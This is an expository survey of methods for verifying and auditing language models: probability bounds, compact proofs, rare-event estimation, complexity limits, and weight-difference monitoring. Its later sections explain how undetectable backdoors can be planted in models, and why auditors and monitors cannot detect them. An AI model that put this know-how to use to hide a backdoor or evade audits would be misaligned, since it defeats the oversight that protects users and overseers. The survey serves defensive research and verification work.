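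Suppose the prompt asks for somebody's email address, and the first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.7, "Sure" with probability 0.2 and something else with probability 0.1. Before BEAVER has resolved any response, the limits are 0 and 1. It first extends the most probable text, "Sorry", after which the response ends with probability 0.9. That complete response has probability 0.63 and obeys the rule, so the lower limit rises to 0.63. BEAVER then extends "Sure", which is followed by a listed address and the end of the response with probability 0.6. This violation has probability 0.12, so the upper limit falls to 0.88. The remaining 0.25 is unresolved. The limits are valid whenever the search stops, because BEAVER counts everything unresolved as a violation in the lower limit and as a pass in the upper one.

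The user sets a tolerance ε, and the search ends when no unresolved text has a probability above ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always continuing from the most probable text reaches any tolerance in the fewest runs of the model. This is because adding a token never makes a text more probable, so every method has to continue from each unfinished text above ε, and BEAVER continues only from those. The theorem doesn't show that this order narrows the gap between the limits fastest. The gap can also be wide when ε is small, because the probabilities of many improbable responses add up. On one set of prompts with ε at 0.001, the average limits for the smallest model were 68.4% and 90.8%.

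Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three rules. The privacy rule forbids the listed addresses, which come from a public collection of Enron emails. The code rule forbids anything that a standard detector of insecure C and C++ code flags. The toxicity rule requires the response to score below 0.5 on Detoxify, a small classifier. Each rule had 300 prompts, each combining an ordinary benchmark request with instructions meant to provoke a violation. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that the probability of the response obeying the rule is below 90%, as safe if it proves that the probability is at least 90%, and as open if it proves neither.

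| Model | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes, which is remarkably fast for sound results on a model with 70 billion parameters. But "safe" here allows a violation in one response in ten. For a limit of one in a million, the unresolved part would have to be below one in a million, and in these experiments it was often above one in ten.

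BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method with the same budget, but that method also had to reach certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct responses it drew. An ordinary statistical test is less demanding. The budget of 2,500 runs is enough for at least 78 responses of 32 tokens, and if 78 responses contain no violations, the rule of three puts the violation rate below 4% with 95% confidence. BEAVER's advantage is that its answer is certain and another auditor can reproduce it, which matters more for a certificate than for everyday testing.

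Each proof covers one prompt. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treat the 300 prompts as a random sample from a defined collection and calculate a confidence interval. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy collection are risky for every model. This figure is statistical and applies only to that collection.

The proofs also hold only for responses of up to 16 or 32 tokens, drawn from the model's unmodified probabilities. The search grows quickly with length, so the method cannot yet cover harmful answers of several pages. Another experiment avoids part of this limit by fixing the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and bounding only the answer. In two reasoning models, 22% and 49% of the reasoning texts that contained a secure draft of the code led to an answer that BEAVER proved risky, which an auditor who read only the reasoning would have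 missed.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

BEAVER runs the model without examining how it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead start from the weights in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their idea is that someone who understands how a network computes its answers should be able to prove that it works without trying every input.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They call this task Max-of-K, here with K = 4. It has only 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could run all of them and measure the true accuracy, which averages 99.92%.

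The researchers then worked out the mechanism. The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a number gets about 41 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 3. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This knowledge shortens the proof. Attention averages what it copies, so in the input 5, 9, 20, 7, a mixture of 5 and 9 cannot push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. If the model is right on simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 20, 7 and 9, 9, 20, 7, it must be right on the original. So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Shorter proofs group more cases together and assume the worst case for each group.

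| Proof | Accuracy proven, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic: at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic: also treat similar small numbers as a group | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Quadratic: also use cheaper bounds on what the explanation leaves out | 28.3% | 2 million |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive check, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Guaranteed accuracy falls quickly as proofs get shorter still, but combining terms that cancel before taking minimums can recover some of it. Suppose one part of a network contributes y, another contributes −y plus a remainder between −0.1 and 0.1, and y can be anything from 0 to 10. Taking the minimum of each part separately gives 0 − 10.1 = −10.1. Moving the −y into the first part before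 taking the minimum gives −0.1, which is correct. This trick raises the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof guarantees from 34.9% to 70.2%.

These proofs remain valid even if the explanation they use is mistaken. The calculation gives a valid lower limit on accuracy for any network of this design, and a bad explanation only makes that limit low. An auditor could therefore use the developer's explanation without trusting it. However, the proofs only guarantee average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.31% allows errors on nearly 800,000 inputs, which is more than enough for a backdoor.

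The main obstacle is the part of the network that nobody can explain, even when it looks negligible. In these models, the explained pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next largest pattern. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices, each with its own small unexplained part. A proof that approximates each matrix separately has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. Its limit on the total error is then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the proof vacuous. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

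Later work has extended the method to other small networks. Two teams had published contradictory explanations of networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to compare these explanations with a new one, which gives shorter proofs that guarantee higher accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) covers MLPs, which the Max-of-K models lack, and aims for proofs whose length grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare four ways of explaining networks and consider compact proofs a promising one, although Jaburi had contributed to a proof in the original paper.

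People wrote all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a route to automation. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proof follows the reconstruction error from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error

K is the layer's sensitivity. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.1 of new error, the limit on the total error is 0.1 after the first layer, 1.5 after the fourth and about 105,000 after the twentieth. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but too loose to be informative for the whole model. Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron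 of one layer, a crosscoder trained to avoid this overlap retained 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

Other researchers prove narrower statements about mechanisms. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies facts about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for all small changes to one input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) examines whether a circuit extracted from a model makes the same decisions as a short program on every input in a declared range, and explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models. Such results could support a mechanism claim, but only for the circuit and range of inputs they cover.

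### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to deal with compounding errors might be to stop assuming the worst case. If a hundred errors are each 0.1 in size, a proof has to allow for a total of 10, but if their signs are independent, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1. An argument that relies on such an assumption without proving it is called a heuristic argument. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work on compact proofs, has studied these arguments since 2022.

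Heuristic arguments can help estimate the probability of failures too rare to find by random testing. Suppose a model produces a catastrophic output only when two internal features are active together, and each is active on one input in 100,000. Multiplying these rates, which assumes the features are independent, gives an estimated failure rate of one in 10 billion without requiring an observed failure. At that rate, a million random tests would almost certainly find no failures. But if training has linked the two features, the estimate could be far too low, so the method has to detect any such link.

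ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. For example, a formula gives the average output of one ReLU whose input follows a standard normal distribution as 0.399. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would estimate this number with a typical error of about 0.006. In a deeper network, the values are no longer exactly normal after the first layer, so ARC's algorithm carries forward a summary of their distribution, including the mean, spread and some deviations from a normal curve.

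In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported that its algorithm beats sampling on networks with random weights. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code. With the computation that sampling needs for N inputs, it also sometimes estimated rare-event probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

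The method depends on these networks being untrained, because training creates exactly the kind of structure that an independence assumption ignores. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record this structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator as "advice". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step. It also identifies the most neglected part of the plan as the specification problem, which is how to define a catastrophe mathematically so that its probability can be estimated.

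*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests related methods on small trained language models. The methods estimate how often a model's most probable next token is a particular target when the input comes from a specified source. Some search for inputs that produce the target and then correct for the search, so an input drawn a thousand times as often as the source would draw it counts for a thousandth as much. Others fit a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolate to values that no sampled input produced.

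In one small model, the two search methods had average error scores of 2.2 and 3.3 across eight kinds of text, compared with 3.8 for the better extrapolation method and 6.5 for always giving the same estimate. Searching worked better, but it requires finding an input that triggers the behaviour, which a well-hidden backdoor would prevent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A certificate for a critical system would need estimates in that range, but the event is still the choice of one token, which is much easier to define than harm.

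In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director writes that nobody can yet analyse GPT-5.6's weights to predict how often it will solve a simple kind of maths problem. ARC's plan assumes that every behaviour of a network has an explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. He thinks the first assumption is very likely true and the second is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. If the work fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, again for random networks.

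### Translating a transformer into an automaton

Another approach is to replace the model with something that existing tools can analyse, such as a weighted automaton. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states, and each token moves it from one state to another with a certain weight. Multiplying the weights along each path through the states and adding the products gives the automaton's value for a text. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing and checking these automata.

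Agarwal and colleagues describe how to translate a single-layer transformer into an automaton. They first rewrite attention as a calculation that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals. They then make a table of the model's outputs, with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. If a few patterns are enough to reconstruct the whole table, an automaton with one state per pattern computes the same outputs. Otherwise the automaton is an approximation, and its error depends on the part of the table that the patterns can't reconstruct.

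The table is too large for this to work on real models. With 50,000 tokens and beginnings of up to three tokens, it would have more than 10^14 rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the method on a real transformer. They mostly sketch their proofs, and the first construction contains a small mistake. Its running total is already an average, but the last step divides by the total attention again, which makes the result wrong even for a text of one token. Removing that division corrects the mistake. The paper is best read as a statement of what a translation would require.

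### The Guaranteed Safe AI debate

Gross and colleagues cite a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. This addresses a gap in BEAVER's rules, which cover the text of a response but not its consequences.

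For example, a robot might move at 1 metre per second and brake when an obstacle is 0.3 metres away. If the world model assumes a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the robot stops after 0.10 metres, and a verifier can prove that it never hits a stationary obstacle. On an oily floor with a coefficient of 0.1, the robot needs 0.51 metres to stop and hits the obstacle, even though the proof is correct for the dry floor.

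Dickson made this kind of objection in 2024, arguing that the risk lies in the world model and the specification. A proof concerns a mathematical description, which leaves out more as the situation gets more complicated. Friction can be described with one number, but a world model for a chatbot would have to predict what millions of people do after reading its answers, and its specification would have to define which of those outcomes are acceptable.

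Defenders of the proposal can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious. If it allows any friction from 0.1 upwards, the verifier will reject the robot until it brakes at more than 0.51 metres, and the new proof will cover both floors. A monitor can also measure the friction and stop the robot if the friction falls outside the assumed range. People who rely on tests also make assumptions about the world, usually without writing them down, and critics can challenge assumptions more easily when they are written in a world model.

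These replies are convincing for machines with a narrow task and well-understood physics, but much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because a world model that covered everything a reader might do would rule out almost every useful answer. The proposal may still be useful for language models in a more limited role. If a model writes a control program for the robot, the verifier can check the program without examining the model's weights, and the guarantee then applies to the program rather than the model.

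### Which results are proofs about weights

| Result | What it gives | Status | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER, one prompt | Limits on the probability of obeying a rule | Proof, obtained by running the model | Up to 70 billion parameters |
| BEAVER, many prompts | Minimum share of risky prompts | Statistical estimate | Up to 70 billion parameters |
| Compact proofs | Minimum accuracy over all inputs | Proof from the weights | About 8,300 parameters for Max-of-K |
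| Crosscoder proofs | Limit on the error of an explanation | Informative for single layers only | 33 million parameters |
| Low-probability estimation | Probability of a rare token | Estimate | Small language models |
| ARC's estimator | Average output and rare events | Estimate from the weights | Random networks |
| Weighted automata | Approximation of a one-layer transformer | Proof sketch | Not tried on real transformers |

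Compact proofs are the only results in the table that both follow from the weights and cover every input of a trained model. BEAVER's proofs also depend on the exact weights, since changing them can change every probability, but they contain no information about the mechanism or about other prompts. A developer could put a BEAVER proof in a certificate today. It would have to specify the weights, the prompt, the rule, the maximum length and how the software draws tokens. Any customer with a copy of the weights could then repeat the calculation.

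## Limits on what any auditor can decide from the weights

Two groups of theorems limit what any verification tool can do, even though the tools improve every year. Results in complexity theory describe how fast the work of verification can grow with the size of the network, and results in cryptography show what a supplier can hide even from an auditor who has all the weights.

### How the form of a question sets its difficulty

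In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm classifies questions about a network by how often they switch between "for all" and "there exists".

The warehouse robot's stopping rule, which has no switch, requires a speed of 0 for all inputs with an obstacle within one metre. If the network breaks the rule, a single counterexample proves it. Problems where every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check form the class co-NP. Checking such a rule for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in the class. A method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast method.

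Suppose the sticker is a grid of 20 squares, each black or white, so there are about a million possible stickers. To check for a backdoor, an auditor must determine whether at least one of them makes the robot drive faster than 1 metre per second at every distance. The auditor can justify a "yes" with a sticker and a proof that it works at every distance, but a "no" requires finding, for each of the million stickers, a distance at which it fails. Wurm proves that this kind of question is complete for Σ2P, which is one level above co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes. An auditor therefore cannot always answer it with a manageable number of calls to a rule checker, unless the levels of the hierarchy turn out to be the same, which few researchers expect.

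The theorem covers only triggers that sit in a fixed part of the input, take values from a finite list, and work on every input that carries them. A trigger phrase for a language model, however, can appear anywhere in the input, and an attacker may be satisfied if it works 99% of the time. For triggers that can take any real value, Wurm shows only that the problem's complexity is no higher than this level.

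The difference between finite and continuous triggers also affects practical tools. Many of them search with gradients, so they let each square of the sticker take any shade of grey. A half-grey square may activate neither the part of the network that responds to black nor the part that responds to white. A harmless network can look backdoored in that state, even though no real sticker can produce it. Wurm suggests this may be why such tools often report triggers that nobody planted.

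A third kind of question lets the parameters vary, such as whether the robot still stops whenever an obstacle is within 0.8 metres if a fault can move each of its four parameters by up to 0.01. It does, because the value that enters the ReLU is at most 0.21·0.8 + 0.01 − 0.19 = −0.012. We can find the worst case by hand with four parameters, but in general this question is of a different mathematical type from one about fixed weights. A network with fixed weights multiplies an unknown input only by constants, so each case that a verifier examines is a set of linear inequalities. When the weights can vary, the formula for the speed contains a product of three unknowns, which are the output weight, the distance weight and the distance.

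Wurm proves that checking safety under such changes is ∀ℝ-complete for ReLU networks. The class ∀ℝ contains questions about whether a condition on polynomials holds for all real numbers, and it is not known to lie within the polynomial hierarchy. The problem is just as hard when the permitted changes shrink as the network grows. The proof relies on networks that use some parameters in two places, as image networks commonly do. Wurm leaves open the cases where the network uses every parameter only once and where only one parameter is faulty.

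| Question | Form | Difficulty for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network obey a rule on every input? | For all inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Is the output independent of a secret part of the input? | For all pairs of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a trigger that works on every input? | There exists a trigger, for all inputs | Σ2P-complete for a finite list of trigger values |
| Can a thief remove a watermark without changing ordinary behaviour? | There exists a network, for all inputs | At most Σ2P, if the new weights have limited precision |
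| Does a rule survive every small change to the parameters? | For all parameters, for all inputs | ∀ℝ-complete |

The first two rows are useful in practice because a tool that checks rules or compares networks can also check for leaks of secret inputs, once someone rewrites the question in a suitable form. The last row explains why engineers protect parameter memory with redundancy and error-correcting codes instead of trying to prove every possible fault harmless. A claim that a safeguard survives every small fine-tuning update has the same form, so it would also be hard for current verifiers to check.

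### What worst-case results leave open

None of these results makes the safety of a particular network undecidable. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly, however long it runs. A network on a real computer accepts a finite number of inputs, so a program could in principle try them all. If the robot stores distance in 32 bits, there are about 4.3 billion possible readings, and a computer could test each one with and without the sticker within minutes. A language model with a limit on prompt length also has a finite number of possible prompts, but far too many to try.

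In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer encoder, a transformer that reads a text and classifies it, give a particular answer. They show that the problem is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, but decidable when the encoder computes with fixed-width numbers, as real computers do. Even then, some versions of the problem are NEXPTIME-hard, so no method can solve every case quickly.

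Hardness results of this kind describe how verification time grows for the worst networks of each size, so an auditor can't use them to predict how long one existing model will take. Wurm proves them by translating logic puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a statement that can be true or false, and the output counts how many of the puzzle's conditions hold. A checker that could always find the highest possible output would therefore solve every such puzzle. The ACAS Xu networks, which are trained to avoid aircraft collisions, don't encode logic puzzles, and the best verifiers now settle every competition question about them.

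*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hard cases do not depend on weights lining up exactly, because networks close to them can be hard to verify too. In the paper's setting, an adversary picks a network, and random noise then shifts every parameter slightly. Assuming that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve all problems in NP, no exact verifier can be fast on average over this noise for every network the adversary might pick. The result doesn't show that ordinary training leads to such networks, because the adversary still chooses the starting point.

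A supplier who wants to deceive an auditor can also choose the starting point. This supplier needs a way to produce models that are reliably hard to analyse, which worst-case hardness does not provide, and must also know the secret that the auditor cannot find. Cryptographers have studied problems with both properties for decades.

### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines undetectability as a guessing game. An auditor receives a classifier and must guess whether it came from an honest trainer or from one who planted a backdoor, with each equally likely. The backdoor lets the holder of a secret key change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. It is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.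 An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that any classifier can contain an undetectable backdoor if the auditor can only query the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. If the auditor also has the architecture, all the weights and the training data, the proof covers a much smaller class of models. These are networks with one hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts, so that training changes only the output layer. For networks with a cosine activation, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the encryption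 designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The proof for ReLU networks assumes that certain hidden patterns in random data are hard to find, which is a less established assumption.

In the white-box result, the trainer needs to control only the random numbers to plant the backdoor, and can still run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. An audit that checks the code, the data and the finished weights would therefore miss the backdoor.

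The theorem is compatible with sound verification. If a verifier proves that no slight change to an input can alter a network's answer, that network has no backdoor of this kind, whoever supplied it. But an efficient verifier must usually fail to prove this even for the honest models in the theorem's class, because otherwise it could distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. By contrast, in a network built for verification, such as one that clips the robot's speed to a safe limit, a proof of the stopping rule holds even against a malicious supplier, though it excludes only backdoors that would break that rule.

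Large language models have many trained layers, so the 2022 white-box theorem does not apply to them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to some deeper networks and to language models. Its proof depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for making a program's inner workings unreadable. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that this technique is far too slow for practical use, and that even the models without backdoors in the proof must contain obfuscated programs. An auditor could reasonably refuse to certify a model that contains such programs.

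*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary et al., 2026) extends computational undetectability to pretrained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also deals with modern trained networks, but it only conjectures that no practical test would work.

### A backdoor that is not a fact about the weights

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input to far fewer numbers. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Unlike the backdoor in the 2022 paper, this one lets its owner take any input and find a different one that the model maps to almost the same output. For example, it might make two different people look alike to a face-recognition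 system.

Their guarantee holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the honest and backdoored models differ statistically by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million numbers compressed to 100, this is √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01, so an auditor in the guessing game would be right at most about 50.5% of the time.

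Unlimited computing power doesn't help an auditor, because honestly trained models in this class also contain such pairs of inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find the pairs efficiently without a key, but a dishonest trainer has one. The same weights could have come from an honest or a dishonest trainer, so an auditor can't tell from them whether the trainer has a key.

Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the 2022 work for not addressing how much advantage the key gives its owner. In one of its white-box constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. The customer's model would still be vulnerable, but the supplier would have no special power over it. In the newer result, the key owner's advantage grows exponentially with n/m. A developer could also use this advantage honestly, by revealing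 a pair of inputs to prove that they trained the model.

### Backdoors installed through training data

Most known backdoors in language models come from poisoned training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that these backdoors cannot have the same protection as cryptographic ones. If the attacker's rule for which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the model has to learn the rule from those labels. A defender with a comparable set of labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too, so the attacker cannot choose a rule that the model can learn but the defender cannot.

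Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret factor, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024, and called the list a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Under both rules, about half the lists were triggers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

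| Rule | Backdoored model's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret factors | 50–51% | 48–51% |

These results are for 10,000 trigger examples. Under the hard rule, the models still separated 82–87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. On three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word combinations as triggers, the attacker's accuracy averaged 79–90% and the defender's averaged 80–88%.

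The argument assumes that the defender already has representative examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself provide these examples. In one experiment, the defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked when the trigger required a few particular strings to appear together, but it needed more examples as the number of strings grew. With ten strings, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

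The condition makes the result much more useful after an attack than before one. An investigator who has collected triggers from an incident can train a filter to recognise new ones, but an auditor who has found no triggers has nothing to train on and cannot tell whether any exist. Kaneko states explicitly that the theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor is present. Even the reconstructed rule only classifies inputs, and an auditor who can recognise the malicious output could already do that by running the suspect model.

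The distinction between poisoned data and constructed weights still matters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), which looks for triggers by comparing weights, notes that the impossibility results all assume a supplier who constructs the weights. They don't apply to models from an honest developer who accidentally downloaded poisoned documents, or to models with backdoors planted by fine-tuning, like those Hubinger and colleagues made in *Sleeper Agents*. No known theorem rules out detection in such models, and how often it succeeds has to be measured by experiment.

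### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if there is a way to disable it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

The customer can usually find the correct answer for a suspicious input without querying the model on it directly. Suppose a model should return the last two digits of 7x for any whole number x from 0 to 99, but an attacker has corrupted its answers for x = 20 and one other hidden input. The customer picks a random number u, say 35, and queries the model on 20 + 35 = 55 and on 35. The answers are 85 and 45, which differ by 40, the correct answer for 20. If the sum exceeds 99, the customer keeps its last two digits. Each query on its own is random, and only 2 of the 100 inputs are corrupted, so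 the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 4%. With five independent choices of u, a majority vote would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

This method works because the correct answers follow a simple pattern that links different inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. A customer can check every assumption these versions make about the model, and doesn't need its weights. For a language model, the method would need a comparable pattern linking the correct answer to one request with the correct answers to random other requests, and nobody has described one. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

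Other ways of neutralising a backdoor have weaker guarantees. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse smoothing, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the outputs. Smoothing helps only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and a supplier who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger change. More noise also reduces the model's accuracy. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker who targets one particular input can corrupt all the inputs around it, so the average will be wrong too.

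Further training may not remove a backdoor either. The 2022 paper proves that anyone can rewrite a network, at a similar size and without changing its outputs, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. An auditor would probably notice that such a network cannot learn. The paper leaves open whether backdoors that are undetectable from the weights can also survive further training.

### Control of the training process

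A clean audit of the weights cannot certify that a model has no backdoor if the supplier may have built the weights to deceive. This has been proven only for particular classes of model, and there is no known practical way to hide a backdoor in a frontier language model with the same guarantee. But to certify absence, an auditor would need a proof that hiding one this way is impossible, and nobody has one. The certificate can list the searches that found nothing, or state an exact rule that the model provably satisfies.

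A stronger claim than the weights alone can support needs evidence about how the model was made. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss verified training, in which the supplier gives a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly. Controlling the random numbers used in training can be enough to plant a backdoor, so the proof has to cover them too. The customer can supply the numbers, the supplier can prove that they were drawn properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

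Such proofs require much more computation than the training itself. They also assume that the customer decides how to train the model and pays the supplier only for computing power. A company that buys a frontier model also buys the developer's expertise, including the choice of data, architecture and training method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider that situation much harder and leave it to future work. Until someone solves it, an auditor of such a model has to rely partly on training records and on people who watched the training.

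## Auditing a model by comparing its weights with a trusted version

Many AI models are made by downloading a published model, fine-tuning it and uploading the result. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B on one public hub. The uploader often keeps the training data private, but anyone can download the parent model, subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned version, and examine only what changed. The theorems about undetectable backdoors don't rule out this method for models that were only fine-tuned.

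### From two sets of weights to a suspicious token

The auditor first needs a trusted reference, an earlier or parent version of the model that the auditor accepts as sound. The next step is to subtract the reference's weights from the audited model's, matrix by matrix, which gives the weight difference ΔW. If a matrix receives the activations a, fine-tuning has changed its output by

W_audited·a − W_reference·a = ΔW·a

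Subtracting the original warehouse robot's four parameters from the backdoored version's gives (0, 2, 0, 0), which shows that only the sticker weight changed. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. Fine-tuning for speed broke the stopping rule by changing one weight by only 0.05, while rescaling changed three parameters by 1.8, 1.8 and 0.9 and left every speed the same.

In a large model, ΔW contains billions of numbers, so the auditor needs a way to summarize it. Singular value decomposition, which Ponkshe and colleagues used to look for a safety subspace, splits the change in a weight matrix into directions. Each direction has a strength and pairs a pattern in the matrix's input with the pattern that the change adds to its output. If a change has two directions, with strengths 3 and 1, the first accounts for 3²/(3² + 1²) = 90% of its squared size.

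Strong directions and high scores can still be harmless, because every fine-tune of the same parent tends to amplify the same things. Khilar scored every token in a vocabulary by how strongly ΔW acts on it, and found that the scores for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore also computes the scores for several clean fine-tunes and asks how unusual the suspect's score is for each token:

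standardised score = (suspect's score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose one token scores 3.4 in the suspect model, while the clean models average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its standardised score is (3.4 − 2.0)/0.2 = 7, so it deserves attention. Another token has a higher raw score of 5.0, but the clean models average 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so its standardised score is only about 0.3 and it does not deserve attention.

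A handful of clean models gives only a rough estimate of how much scores vary, so a score of seven standard deviations is not the overwhelming evidence it would be if the scores followed a normal curve. In Khilar's experiments, the highest standardised score from a clean model was 0.9 in one part of the network and 14.7 in another. The auditor should therefore set the alarm threshold using further clean models kept aside for this, not a statistical table.

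Published methods combine these steps differently. For example, Khilar's method doesn't use singular value decomposition, while Zhong and Raghunathan's method does but works without clean fine-tunes.

### Monitoring the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses ΔW to monitor a model in operation. In each layer, it takes the 20 strongest directions from the attention output matrix and the 20 strongest from the MLP output matrix, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. While the model handles ordinary requests, the monitor measures how closely the activations line up with each direction and records the lowest and highest values. If a later input produces a value outside the recorded range for any direction, the monitor flags the input and widens the range.

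The false alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic. After n ordinary inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new lowest or highest value for a given direction is at most about 2/n. With 1,280 directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2,560/n, which falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can fall faster, because one unusual input often sets new extremes for several directions at once.

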